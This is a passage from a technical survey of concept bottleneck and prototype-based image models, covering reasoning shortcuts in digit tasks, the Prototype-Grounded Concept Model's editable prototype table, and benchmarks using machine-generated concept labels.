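If the count is zero, right answers are enough. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that every model that fits the answers as well as possible then has the intended semantics, under three assumptions:

- Each image determines its true concepts, so no digit is ambiguous.
- The true concepts determine the answer.
- The task predictor gains nothing by hedging between concepts that lead to different answers. This property is called extremality.

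Extremality requires a task predictor to be less certain when the encoder splits its probability between concepts that lead to different answers. Suppose the predictor is certain of "odd" for the digits 3 and 4 and certain of "even" for 3 and 5. If the encoder gives the first pair a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3, the probability of "odd" should be 0.7. Without this assumption, a model might fit the answers perfectly with a mixture of concepts, which the count would exclude because it covers only definite outputs. Models that reason with probabilities over logical rules satisfy extremality, but a linear layer does so only if its weights strongly favour one answer for each combination of concepts.

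Digit addition meets the condition if the same encoder processes each image separately and the training data contain all pairs. Two 3s add up to 6 and two 5s to 10. If the encoder gave 3 and 5 the same value, the task predictor would receive the same input for both pairs and could not produce both sums. Every digit must therefore have its own value, and the training sums then determine the answer for every pair of values. This argument fails for parity, because a digit added to itself always gives an even number.

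The result fits the experiment in which Barbiero and colleagues' model learned to add digits without concept labels, but few practical tasks are as favourable. On CUB, an encoder could give each of the 200 species its own arbitrary pattern of 112 values, and a suitable task predictor could then classify every bird correctly, whatever concept names were attached to the values.

### Matching learned concepts to true ones

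When a model learns without concept labels, its values have no reliable names, so nobody can score them directly. Bortolotti and colleagues first use labelled test images to match the values to the true concepts. They measure how strongly each learned value correlates with each true one, and the standard Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. If the model usually outputs 8 when the image shows a 4, the algorithm pairs its 8 with the true 4.

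They then compute four scores between 0 and 1:

- The answer score is an F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most cases of each answer and is usually right when it gives that answer.
- The concept score is the same measure for the concepts, after matching.
- Collapse measures how many values the model fails to use. It equals 1 − p/m, where m is the number of possible values and p the number that the model outputs.
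- For the rule score, the task predictor receives the true concepts, renamed according to the matching, and its answers get an F1 score.

The parity shortcut uses two of the ten digits, so its collapse is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The matching can pair each of these two values with only one true digit, so 20% of the digits are labeled correctly. For each of the two matched digits, the model finds every case, but only one in five of its predictions of that digit is correct, which gives an F1 score of 0.33. The other eight digits score 0, so the average over all ten is 0.07.

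A model can have low collapse and still learn the wrong concepts. Marconato and colleagues point out that a model that swaps 0 and 1 under a fixed rule has a collapse of zero. A value also counts as used if the model outputs it even once, so a model can use all ten values and still mix up the digits. Matching, by contrast, can repair swapped names but not merged concepts, because a value that covers five digits has no single correct digit to match.

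All of these measures require test data with concept labels. When no labels are available, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several models and comparing their concepts. If a task with fixed rules has no shortcuts, models that answer perfectly must agree on the concepts, so disagreement proves that shortcuts exist. Agreement is much weaker evidence that there are none, since all the models may have learned the same easy shortcut.

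### Addition and parity in practice

Bortolotti and colleagues compared six models, none of which received concept labels. DeepProbLog was given the correct rule, while the others had to learn theirs. The CBM's task predictor assigned a weight to each pair of digits. The self-explaining network also had to reconstruct the images, and Deep Symbolic Learning stored its rule as a table of answers. The last two models were a version of Deep Symbolic Learning that used probabilistic logic, and an ensemble that combined one learned rule with several encoders. The scores are averages over five runs:

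| Model | Addition: answers | Addition: concepts | Addition: rules | Parity: answers | Parity: concepts | Parity: collapse | Parity: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | given | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | given |
| CBM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
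| The same with probabilistic logic | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

On addition, most models learned the right digits and the right rule, as the theorem predicts. On parity, the models' answers were nearly as accurate as on addition, or more accurate, but no model's concept score reached 0.5, and the learned rules did about as well as guessing or worse. Even DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule, merged many of the digits.

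Both versions of Deep Symbolic Learning had a collapse of 0.80 and a concept score of 0.07, the same values calculated above for a model that only tells odd from even. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute such results to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find the simplest solution that works. A shortcut that merges concepts may therefore be more likely than its share of the count suggests.

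The CBM's results on addition depended on a small extra training term that encouraged it to use many different concept values. Without that term, it still scored 0.98 on the answers, but only 0.74 on the concepts and 0.37 on the rules. This does not contradict the theorem, since the CBM's task predictor need not satisfy extremality, but it shows that a guarantee for the task does not ensure that every model trained on it learns the intended concepts.

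### Scenes with several objects

The third task used CLEVR scenes with two to four objects and three classes. One class required a large cube and a large cylinder, and another required a large blue sphere and a small yellow one. A detector first cut out the objects so the models could process each one separately. All three models scored 0.99 on the answers, but their concept scores were between 0.19 and 0.25, and the two learned rules scored 0.01.

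One reason is that the class definitions mention only two of the eight colours, so a model does not need to tell a red object from a green one to answer correctly. Another is the number of combinations. Each object can have 96 combinations of colour, shape, material and size, so scenes with up to four objects have about 86 million, far more than any training set could cover. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore had to simplify the task predictor, and they checked the rules on only 100 random combinations.

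### When the training data lack a combination

On the biased parity task, where no training pair had an even digit before an odd one, Bortolotti and colleagues tested two kinds of supervision on the CBM. Concept labels told the encoder which digit each image showed. Rule supervision bypassed the encoder and trained the task predictor on true digits together with the right answer. The table gives the answer scores:

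| Concept labels | Rule supervision | Kinds of pairs seen in training | Even digit first, odd second |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| full | none | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| full | full | 0.97 | 0.97 |

When trained with only the answers as supervision, the model got almost every pair of the missing kind wrong. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so it must have learned a rule that is consistently wrong for these pairs, such as subtraction.

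Full concept labels raised the score only to 0.40. The encoder learned the digits, but the task predictor had never received an even digit followed by an odd one, and nothing in its training determined what to answer. The model answered well on the missing pairs only when it was trained with both kinds of supervision. But the rule score for those pairs was 0.69 and varied widely between runs, so Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that the learned rule was still not the intended one.

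Rule supervision alone achieved nothing, which is surprising because the correct rule treats both orders alike, so concepts that work for a 3 followed by a 2 should also work for a 2 followed by a 3. This may be because rule supervision used definite digits, while the encoder could output a mixture of probabilities over several digits. The task predictor may have learned the right answers for definite digits but still behaved differently on mixtures.

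### What the remedies achieved

Bortolotti and colleagues also tested remedies on the ordinary parity task, where the training data contain all pairs. They added concept labels two digits at a time and combined these labels with the other methods.

Concept labels improved every score, but a few labels may not rule out the main shortcut. If only the 3s and the 4s have labels, a model can output 3 for every odd digit and 4 for every even one without contradicting any label. On the biased task, a CBM with labels for two of the ten digits still had a concept score of 0.07. Marconato and colleagues report in their overview that, with fixed rules, concept labels prevented shortcuts in the digit and CLEVR tasks but not on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving images.

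Rule supervision made no clear difference on its own. The theory predicts this, because the parity task has shortcuts even when the model has the correct rule from the start.

Reconstruction requires the model to rebuild the images from its concepts, which should be impossible if it outputs the same value for a 3 and a 7. In theory, this would give the model the intended semantics on this task, because once every digit had its own value, the training pairs would determine the rest of the rule. In practice, reconstruction did not improve the concepts or the rules, probably because the model also rebuilds the images from unlabelled numbers for handwriting style. The guarantee holds only if those numbers carry no information about the digit. Otherwise, the model can rebuild a 7 from them even when its concept value is 1.

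Entropy maximisation encourages the model to spread its outputs over all the available concept values. It does not determine which value each digit gets. The CBM's small entropy term raised the concept score on addition from 0.74 to 0.99, but on parity the score was 0.09 with the term and 0.08 without it.

Contrastive learning trains the encoder to give similar outputs for altered copies of an image, such as a cropped or blurred 3, and different outputs for different images. It was the only one of these methods that clearly reduced collapse. But the concept and rule scores did not improve, even when Bortolotti and colleagues combined it with reconstruction and entropy maximisation. The models used more values without tying each one to a single digit.

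All the models in these experiments processed each image or object separately, which is itself an effective way to reduce shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts for the digits 0 and 1 under a fixed parity rule. A network that processes both images together has 15, while one that processes them separately has only one, which swaps 0 and 1. In a street scene, however, someone first has to separate the pedestrian from the traffic light, and errors in doing so affect the concepts.

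Another option is to train on several tasks that share the same concepts, so that a shortcut for one task fails on another. Marconato and colleagues suggest asking for both the sum and the product of two digits. Their examples are 4 and 5, with answers 9 and 20, and 3 and 2, with answers 5 and 6. They conclude that only the true digits fit, but they overlook a symmetry, even with only four numbers. Swapping the 4 with the 5 and the 3 with the 2 fits just as well, because the order of the digits doesn't change their sum or product. Also asking which digit is larger would rule out the swap.

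More recent work looks for ways to pin down what concepts mean with less effort. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) found that shortcuts were less common on several digit tasks when each network output corresponded to exactly one logical symbol than when methods passed on soft probabilities. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled example per concept to choose between solutions that fit the answers equally well. This can work if the encoder places images of the same concept close together and apart from other images, so that one example can stand for all of them.

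### Consequences for rule memories

Bortolotti and colleagues did not test CMR, so what follows is an inference. Debot and colleagues train CMR with labels for every concept, which largely protects it against merged digits. Without those labels, it could solve the parity task with the rules "odd if the first digit is 1 and the second is 0" and "odd if the first digit is 0 and the second is 1". These rules would be short, easy to read, and simpler than any correct rulebook for ten digits, so a preference for simple rules would not help a reader find the right ones.

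Full concept labels constrain the encoder, but they do not determine the rules wherever concepts occur together. CMR's prototype term then favours the rule that describes the examples most fully. If every apple in the training photographs is red, the model can learn a rule that requires apples to be red and so reject a green apple, even if it recognises colours perfectly.

The biased parity task would probably cause the same failure. All training examples with an odd sum have an odd digit first and an even digit second, so CMR would learn rules that describe this pattern. A 2 followed by a 3 would satisfy none of these rules, so the model would answer "even".

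A readable memory would have an advantage over the CBM in the experiment, because a person who knows arithmetic could notice that no rule covers a 2 followed by a 3 and add one. But the rule selector learns from examples when to use a rule, and the training data contain no such pairs. The new rule might never take effect unless the person supplied examples of them or applied all the rules at once without the selector.

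The identifiability theorem also doesn't cover most versions of CMR, because it assumes that the task predictor receives only the concepts, while in those versions the selector has access to the image. With that access, perfect answers don't guarantee that the model has learned the intended concepts or rules, even in a task where the shortcut count is zero. On MNIST+, the selector received only the concept predictions, and the task was addition. This is the only case in these experiments where the answers alone can determine the digits.

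## Prototype tables that show what each concept refers to

People need to see the image evidence behind a concept, because concept labels and correct answers don't show what an encoder responds to. Colamonaco and colleagues' Prototype-Grounded Concept Model (PGCM) shows this evidence by predicting concepts from prototypes, which are stored pieces of images.

### From image parts to an answer

A prediction takes four steps:

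1. A segmentation network divides the image into a fixed number of parts and masks everything else. For a face, the parts are the skin, hair, lips and nose.
2. The prototype selector, a neural network, turns each part into an embedding and compares it with the embedding of every prototype.
3. Each part inherits concept values from the prototypes, mostly from the most similar one. The model rounds the results to true or false, so it uses hard concepts.
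4. The task predictor computes the answer from the concepts of all the parts.

With z_i for the embedding of part i and e_j for that of prototype j, the selector gives prototype j the weight

q(j | x_i) = exp(sim(z_i, e_j)) / Σ_k exp(sim(z_i, e_k))

where sim is the dot product of the two embeddings. The weights for each part add up to 1. The probability of a concept is the weighted average of its values across the prototypes.

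Suppose a model has three prototypes, and a new part has similarities of 3, 2 and 1 to them:

| Prototype | Picture | Concepts that are true | Similarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red sphere | red, sphere | 3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | red cube | red, cube | 2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | blue sphere | blue, sphere | 1 | 0.09 |

"Red" gets 0.67 + 0.24 = 0.91 and "sphere" gets 0.67 + 0.09 = 0.76, while "cube" gets 0.24 and "blue" 0.09. After rounding, the model predicts a red sphere.

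### Reading the concept alignment table

The pictures and their concept values form what Colamonaco and colleagues call the concept alignment table. In the example, it defines "red" as follows:

red is true if and only if the part looks like prototype 1 or looks like prototype 2

A person can check this definition by looking at both pictures. If prototype 2 showed a purple cube, they would see the mistake before anyone used the model. Unlike the unlabelled clusters of Neural Concept Binder, these prototypes come with concept names, so the person only has to compare each name with its picture.

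In a model trained on CelebA, one row pairs the concepts "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair" with a picture of hair. The prototypes for "brown hair" show different hairstyles, and Colamonaco and colleagues conclude that hairstyle does not matter for this concept. Strictly, the pictures show only that the model stores brown hair in more than one style.

The definition with "or" also simplifies what the model computes. If the weights were 0.4 for the red sphere, 0.3 for the red cube and 0.3 for a blue cube, "red" would get 0.7 and "cube" 0.6. The model would predict a red cube, although the most similar prototype is a sphere. But if one prototype has more than half the weight and all concept values are 0 or 1, the part gets exactly that prototype's concepts.

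The weights are also relative, so "looks like prototype 1" means "looks more like prototype 1 than like the others". As in Neural Concept Binder, an object unlike anything in the memory is still matched with the closest prototype.

### The four parts of the training objective

Training maximises a lower bound on the joint log-probability of the image parts, concept labels and answers:

−Σ_i KL(q(s_i | x_i) ‖ p(s_i)) + log p(y | c) + Σ_i E[log p(c_i | s_i) + log p(x_i | s_i)]

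Here s_i is the prototype chosen for part i, and E is an average over the prototypes, weighted by q. The four terms have different purposes:

- The regularisation term (KL) measures how far the selector's weights are from being equal. It encourages the selector to try many prototypes during training instead of settling early on a few.
- The task term, log p(y | c), rewards correct answers.
- The concept term, log p(c_i | s_i), rewards prototypes whose concept values match the labels of the parts that select them.
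- The reconstruction term, log p(x_i | s_i), rewards prototypes whose pictures resemble those parts. It depends on the squared difference between the two pictures, pixel by pixel.

The last two terms complement each other. Without the concept term, the selector could group parts by any visual pattern, such as brightness. The reconstruction term is needed because the selector could otherwise assign every part labelled "red" to the same prototype, whatever the picture showed.

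### Keeping hidden information out of the prototypes

Early in training, a decoder network generates each prototype's picture from a learned embedding, which might contain information that the picture does not show. In that case, a prototype that looks like a red sphere could also match blue cubes, and the table would not show why.

To prevent this, the model turns each embedding into a picture and encodes the picture again:

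e'_j = f_enc(f_image(e_j))

It selects prototypes and computes their concept values using only the new embedding e'_j, so any information in e'_j must have passed through the picture.

The second safeguard makes the pictures realistic. Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype with the most similar image part from the training data and keeps that picture fixed. The encoder and the other networks continue to learn, so the concept values attached to a picture can still change.

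Together, the safeguards ensure that only the picture affects the prototype. But a person may not be able to see everything in the picture that affects it, because a neural network can respond to pixel patterns too faint for people to notice.

### Repairing the table

In an example from Colamonaco and colleagues, the table lists a blue cylinder as red. A person can change "red" to "blue" in that row or remove the prototype. Without retraining, either repair affects every later image with a part for which the model would have selected this row.

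Removing a prototype reassigns its parts to the next most similar prototypes, whose concepts may also be wrong. A person can also add a picture to the table, either taken from the data or made by hand. The trained networks compute its embedding and concept values, so the new row needs checking too.

Correcting a model through its prototypes is an older idea. *Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer, Memmel and colleagues, 2021) uses prototypes to help people understand and revise learned concepts. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022), a human supervisor uses a model's explanations to correct prototypes that rely on misleading cues. *Exploiting Interpretable Capabilities with Concept-Enhanced Diffusion and Prototype Networks* also uses concept labels to guide prototypes, in its Concept-Guided Prototype Networks.

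The table also lets one correction on a single image change several concepts. Suppose the part in the example above was really a blue sphere in reddish light. In an ordinary CBM, setting "red" to false would leave "blue" false, so the sphere would have no colour. A PGCM can instead ignore every prototype with "red". Prototype 3 then gets all the weight, "blue" becomes true and "sphere" stays true.

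But this kind of correction can also make a correct value wrong. If the part was a blue cube that the model mistook for a red cube, ruling out the red prototypes would again leave only the blue sphere, which has the right colour but the wrong shape. Users can avoid this by correcting only the wrong concept, as in an ordinary CBM, or by telling the model which prototype a part resembles.

### Finding and repairing misaligned concepts

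To test the repairs, Colamonaco and colleagues trained PGCMs to add two handwritten digits, each coloured red, green or blue at random. They labelled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s in the training and validation data. Some prototypes then had concepts that did not match their pictures. The table shows concept accuracy on correctly labelled test data, in percent:

| Repair | Before | After |
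|---|---|---|
| Removing the wrong prototypes | 92.9 | 96.9 |
| Correcting their concepts | 92.8 | 97.8 |

A PGCM trained on correct labels reached 99.2%, so correcting the rows made up for about three quarters of the loss. The difference between the two repairs is within the variation between runs.

This is good evidence that people can fix a PGCM by editing its table, but the errors were easy to find. The table had only 30 rows, and anyone can see that a picture of a 3 should not have the concept "1". The experiment did not test the harder case in which every label is right but the encoder relies on the wrong evidence.

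### Accuracy and corrections

Colamonaco and colleagues compared the PGCM with a CBM, with CMR and with a Concept Residual Model, which adds a side channel to a CBM. On CelebA, the models predicted whether a person is young, attractive and male from attributes visible in the four parts of the face. The concept scores are balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to cases where a concept is true and cases where it is false, so guessing scores 50%. The averages over three runs, in percent, were as follows:

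| Model | Digits: concepts | Digits: answers | CelebA: concepts | CelebA: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGCM | 99.2 | 99.7 | 78.5 | 83.0 |
| CBM | 99.2 | 99.6 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| Concept Residual Model | 99.0 | 99.4 | 76.8 | 84.8 |
| CMR | 99.0 | 99.2 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| No concepts | – | 99.2 | – | 84.7 |

The PGCM matched the others on digits and scored one point lower than the CBM on the CelebA answers, a small loss in exchange for a table that people can inspect. On CUB, the PGCM and the CBM both predicted about 90% of the concepts and 63% of the species correctly. The CUB model used embeddings of the photographs instead of the photographs themselves, so this result is weaker evidence about whether people can inspect its concepts.

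Colamonaco and colleagues could clearly recognise the concepts in the CelebA prototypes, but more than a fifth of the concept predictions were wrong by the balanced measure. Some CelebA labels are a matter of opinion, and 120 prototypes may be too few for the variety of faces. The selector may also choose the wrong prototype for a new face. A person who checks only the prototype table would not notice these problems.

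When people correct concepts one at a time, ignoring every prototype that conflicts with a correction helps if the concepts are closely related. This raised concept accuracy faster than ordinary corrections on the digits, where confirming a 3 rules out every other digit. The advantage in task accuracy was largest on CUB, perhaps partly because all the birds of a species usually share one list of labels, so one correct attribute rules out many wrong lists. On CelebA, ordinary corrections worked better. A person's hairline is only weakly related to whether their hair is straight, so excluding prototypes with the wrong hairline can replace a correct hair texture with a wrong one.

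The table makes only the concept predictions easier to follow. In these experiments, the PGCM's task predictor was an opaque neural network. The design works with any task predictor, so a rulebook could replace the network, and people could then inspect both the concepts' examples and the rules that use them.

### Similar to the model, similar to people

In a summary for general readers, Colamonaco and colleagues describe the prototypes as images that "define what that word means to the model". But the definition also contains the words "looks like", so a concept's meaning depends both on the stored examples shown in the table and on the learned encoder, which determines which new images the model treats as similar to them.

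Earlier work on prototypes gives reason to doubt that the model and a person would agree. Most of it concerns ProtoPNet, a 2019 model that compares patches of a new image with patches from its training images. Its explanations take the form "this looks like that". For example, it might classify a bird by matching the bird's head to a similar head in a training image.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that such an explanation works only if the model scores two patches as similar exactly when a person finds them similar. They tested both directions on CUB.

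In the first experiment, the researchers changed the pixels of a photograph by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too little for people to see. ProtoPNet then matched a stored picture of a head with the bird's stomach, with high similarity, and still classified the bird correctly. The researchers repeated this with 200 photographs for each of two models and tried to move the matches for each photograph's five most similar prototypes. They moved at least one match in 99.5% of the photographs for one model and 93.0% for the other. Training the models on altered images reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points.

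Someone has to design such changes, but the disturbance in the second experiment can occur by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species with JPEG, a common image format, as might happen if training images came from different sources. Their three models were 80% to 82% accurate on test photographs compressed in the same pattern, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the originals. The models had learned to use traces of compression that people barely notice, but their explanations showed only matching patches of birds and did not reveal this.

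Randomly compressing training photographs of all species made the similarity scores more stable but did not fully solve the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution about prototypes but do not reject them altogether. They are most concerned about fields such as medical imaging, where people cannot easily tell when an explanation is wrong.

A PGCM could fail in the same way. Suppose every training photograph labelled "has stripes" came from a source that compressed its images. The table would show striped animals, and every row would look right. Re-encoding the prototypes would not help, because the traces of compression are in the pixels. Replacing the prototypes with parts of real training images would not help either, because those parts also contain traces of compression.

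Studies in which people judge the matches also find a gap between the models' similarity scores and people's judgments. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate the similarity of image regions that prototype models had matched. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between the model's scores and people's ratings was only 0.06, where 0 means no relation. Participants also found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, so people shown a part next to its prototype may accept the match too readily.

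Newer models are not necessarily closer to human judgement. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people compared 1,156 pairs of matches between prototypes and images. The later methods, except TesNet, did worse than ProtoPNet. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers on such models and concluded that the gap between the two kinds of similarity remains unresolved.

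The model and a person may agree that two patches match, but for different reasons. Elhadri and colleagues note that a match does not show whether the model relied on shape, colour or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this by measuring how much each visual characteristic contributes to a match. In one of its examples, the model matched two patches because of their similar texture, although a person would probably call them different.

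### How far the PGCM answers these objections

Colamonaco and colleagues contrast their model with ProtoPNet and its successors, whose prototypes have no concept labels and so may capture any recurring visual pattern. The user study in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) supports this concern, since participants found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying a class. Concept labels should make a PGCM's prototypes more meaningful, because each prototype must match the labels of the parts that select it.

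They also object that the older models compare internal representations without learning pictures of their prototypes. In a PGCM, every prototype is a picture, and the reconstruction term rewards the selector for choosing one with similar pixels. This makes arbitrary matches less likely, but images with similar pixels do not always look alike to people. A 3 shifted a few pixels to the side may differ more, pixel by pixel, from the original 3 than from an 8 in the original position. At test time, the selector relies on learned embeddings rather than pixels, as ProtoPNet does.

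Masking gives the strongest protection against predicting a concept from the background. In ProtoPNet, a patch's representation can depend on its surroundings, but a PGCM's selector receives only the part that the segmentation network has cut out. If this part contains the zebra without the grass, the selector cannot use the grass to predict "has stripes".

The selector could still use another property of the zebra, such as its short, upright mane. The row "has stripes" would be correct for the zebra, but the selector might also match it to a horse with a similar mane. Changing the row to "no stripes" would then spoil the predictions for real zebras. Adding a picture of such a horse, without stripes, would help only if the encoder gave the two animals different embeddings.

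A wrong row in the table is therefore clear evidence that a concept is misaligned, but a table without wrong rows does not prove that the concept is aligned, because the model may treat new images differently. Varied prototypes make a correct meaning more plausible. For example, if the prototypes for stripes include a striped fish and a striped shirt, the concept is less likely to refer to a mane, since neither has one. A person could also check which new parts the selector assigns to each prototype, or hide the stripes and see whether the assignment changes, as in the occlusion tests on CUB. The experiments with PGCMs cover accuracy, repairs and corrections, but they do not compare the selector's similarity judgements with people's.

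### Parts, pictures and the size of the table

A PGCM depends on accurate segmentation. If the network leaves grass between the zebra's legs, the selector can use the grass again, and if it misses an object, the model cannot predict that object's concepts properly. For the digits and faces, Colamonaco and colleagues had masks that marked the correct parts. For CLEVR-Hans, which contains computer-generated objects like those in CLEVR, they used an existing segmentation model and gave it a box around each object. Scenes can have fewer objects than the PGCM has slots for parts, so the PGCM learned an empty, black prototype for unused slots.

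Someone also has to decide which parts to cut out and which concepts each part can show. For CelebA, Colamonaco and colleagues used only attributes that people can see in the skin, hair, lips or nose. Even then, "big nose" is hard to judge from a picture of the nose alone. A relation such as "the cube is left of the sphere" involves two objects, so it would need a part that contains both.

Other properties are hard to picture. A photograph of a patient may contain no evidence that they smoke, and a model that predicted "smoker" from it would have no picture that a person could check. Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers, and 42 of them deal only with images. They describe one model whose prototypes combine several kinds of data over time, and nobody can turn those prototypes back into a form that people can inspect.

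A picture of a cut-out part can still show more than one property. Elhadri and colleagues describe a model that predicts house prices in a neighbourhood, where each prototype is a large patch containing several features. A person cannot tell which of these features the model uses, and may pick the one they expected.

Finally, the table grows with the number of combinations of properties. The digit model had 30 prototypes, as many as there are combinations of ten digits and three colours. On CLEVR-Hans, accuracy rose with the number of prototypes, and 100 worked best, which is close to the 96 combinations of properties that an object can have. A fifth property with four values would raise the number of combinations to 384. Some parts could get the right concepts from a mixture of prototypes, but Colamonaco and colleagues acknowledge that a larger table makes the model more accurate and takes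 people longer to check.

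## Benchmarks and studies with people

A prototype table lets people examine a concept from inside the model. Researchers also test concepts from outside the model, by comparing them with expert labels or with data the researchers generated themselves, or by asking people to use and judge the model's explanations.

### Concept labels made by machines

Expert labels are expensive, so many recent models take their concept labels from a vision-language model, a network trained on images paired with text. Designers supply a list of concept names, the vision-language model labels every training image, and the CBM learns to reproduce those labels, including any mistakes.

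*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with expert ones. Besides CLIP, it tested Grounding DINO, which looks for objects that fit a description, and LLaVA, which answers questions about an image. The table gives precision and recall in percent. Precision falls when a model marks absent concepts as present, and recall falls when it misses concepts that are present.

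| Labelling model | CUB | CelebA | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53 / 58 | 58 / 65 | 32 / 30 |
| Grounding DINO | 97 / 90 | 56 / 54 | 18 / 64 |
| LLaVA | 92 / 66 | 69 / 67 | 13 / 13 |

The labels were worst on Shapes3D, which has the simplest pictures. Debole and colleagues suspect that its computer-generated scenes look too different from the images the models were trained on. All three models are small by current standards, and newer ones may well do better. The high scores on CUB also need cautious interpretation, because its usual labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph.

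Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs on the machine-made labels. They used the experts' list of concept names throughout, so a poor choice of concepts cannot explain the results. The answers were whether a scene contains a red pill-shaped object (Shapes3D), a celebrity's gender (CelebA) and a bird's species (CUB). All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model and source of labels | Shapes3D: answers | Shapes3D: concepts | CelebA: answers | CelebA: concepts | CUB: answers | CUB: concepts |
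|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, experts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Label-free CBM, CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The label-free CBM answered about as well as the CBM with expert labels on all three datasets, although its concepts were far worse. On CUB, VLG-CBM had much better concepts than the label-free CBM but slightly worse answers. Debole and colleagues conclude that accurate answers and good concepts are not strongly correlated. They describe the concept score as the area under the ROC curve, for which random guessing gives 0.5. Many of their scores are far below that, so comparing them with one another is safer than reading them as absolute values.

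They also measured leakage. They ordered the concepts from the least to the most related to the answer and trained pairs of classifiers on the first ℓ of them, for every ℓ from 1 to the total number k. One classifier in each pair received the true concept values and the other received the model's values. If the model's values predict the answer better, they must carry extra information. The leakage score averages these gaps:

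leakage = (1 / kZ) · Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

Here Z scales the leakage score so that its maximum is 1. On CelebA, the score was 0.41 for the CBM with expert labels, 0.53 for the label-free CBM and 0.92 for VLG-CBM. On CUB, however, the models with machine-made labels scored 0.01 to 0.02, while the expert-labelled one scored 0.10. An inaccurate concept can therefore leak little, so a low leakage score does not show that a concept's name fits.

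### Synthetic benchmarks with known concepts

Expert labels can be wrong too. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using generated data, for which the researchers know every true concept. In its main task, a model sorts drawings of robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents. The researchers wrote a rule that determines each robot's type from a score, which starts at −16.5. Pointy feet add 8 points, and a round head, a round body, antennae, triangular ears and a closed mouth add 6 each. Knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2.

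A robot with a round head, a round body, pointy feet and knees, but none of the other features, scores 6 + 6 + 8 − 3 − 16.5 = 0.5. The probability that it is a Glorp is the logistic function of 4.2 times the score, here 89%. Most robots have scores further from zero, so a model given every feature could classify 99% of robots correctly.

The pool of 7,680 robots contains every combination of body parts, so an encoder cannot predict the knees from the shape of the head, whereas an encoder trained on CUB can predict a bird's wing colour from its head. High concept accuracy on the robots is therefore better evidence that the concepts mean what people intend than high accuracy on photographs where the features occur together.

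The benchmark also shows what happens when a concept is missing. Its robots have ten kinds of feet, five pointy and five flat, but the training data contain only six. People who had seen only those robots might list the six kinds as separate concepts and never define "pointy". For a robot with any other kind of foot, all six concepts are false, and the task predictor cannot tell whether the feet are pointy.

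With every concept corrected, a CBM with this incomplete list classified 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet correctly, and 92% of the others. A CBM with the concept "pointy" reached 91% and 93%. An ordinary network classified 88% of all robots correctly, more than the fully corrected CBM with the incomplete list. Three more flexible designs, including the Concept Embedding Model, did not beat the ordinary network either. The Concept Embedding Model's vectors contained the unfamiliar foot shapes, but in a form that a classifier trained on familiar shapes could not use reliably.

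The researchers also tested concept sets made by machines. The table gives the accuracy of the standard or label-free CBM in percent, before and after they replaced all uncertain concepts with the values in each set's own labels:

| Concept set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts from the true rule | 84.5 | 92.0 |
| Concepts listed from the training robots | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9 | 53.6 |
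| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7 | 64.1 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2 | 68.4 |

Corrections helped when the concepts came from the true rule or from the list with reliable labels, but lowered accuracy with all three machine-made sets. To find out why, the researchers replaced each model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to true or false. This reversed none of the predictions, yet accuracy on the machine-made sets fell by a similar amount. The task predictors must have relied on the exact numbers, which is leakage, and any correction removed that information. The researchers found the same drop on two real datasets.

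No people took part in these experiments. The "expert" was a program, and a language model also made corrections. When a language model had both written the concepts and corrected them, accuracy fell to 41%, worse than guessing between the two types.

In another experiment, the encoder recognised knees no better than chance. Making the task predictor ignore them, as a designer might reasonably do, raised accuracy before corrections. But it cut the gain from correcting every concept from about 8 points to 1 or 2, because knees were the concept that most often needed correcting. Editing CMR's rulebook to mark a concept as irrelevant could have the same effect.

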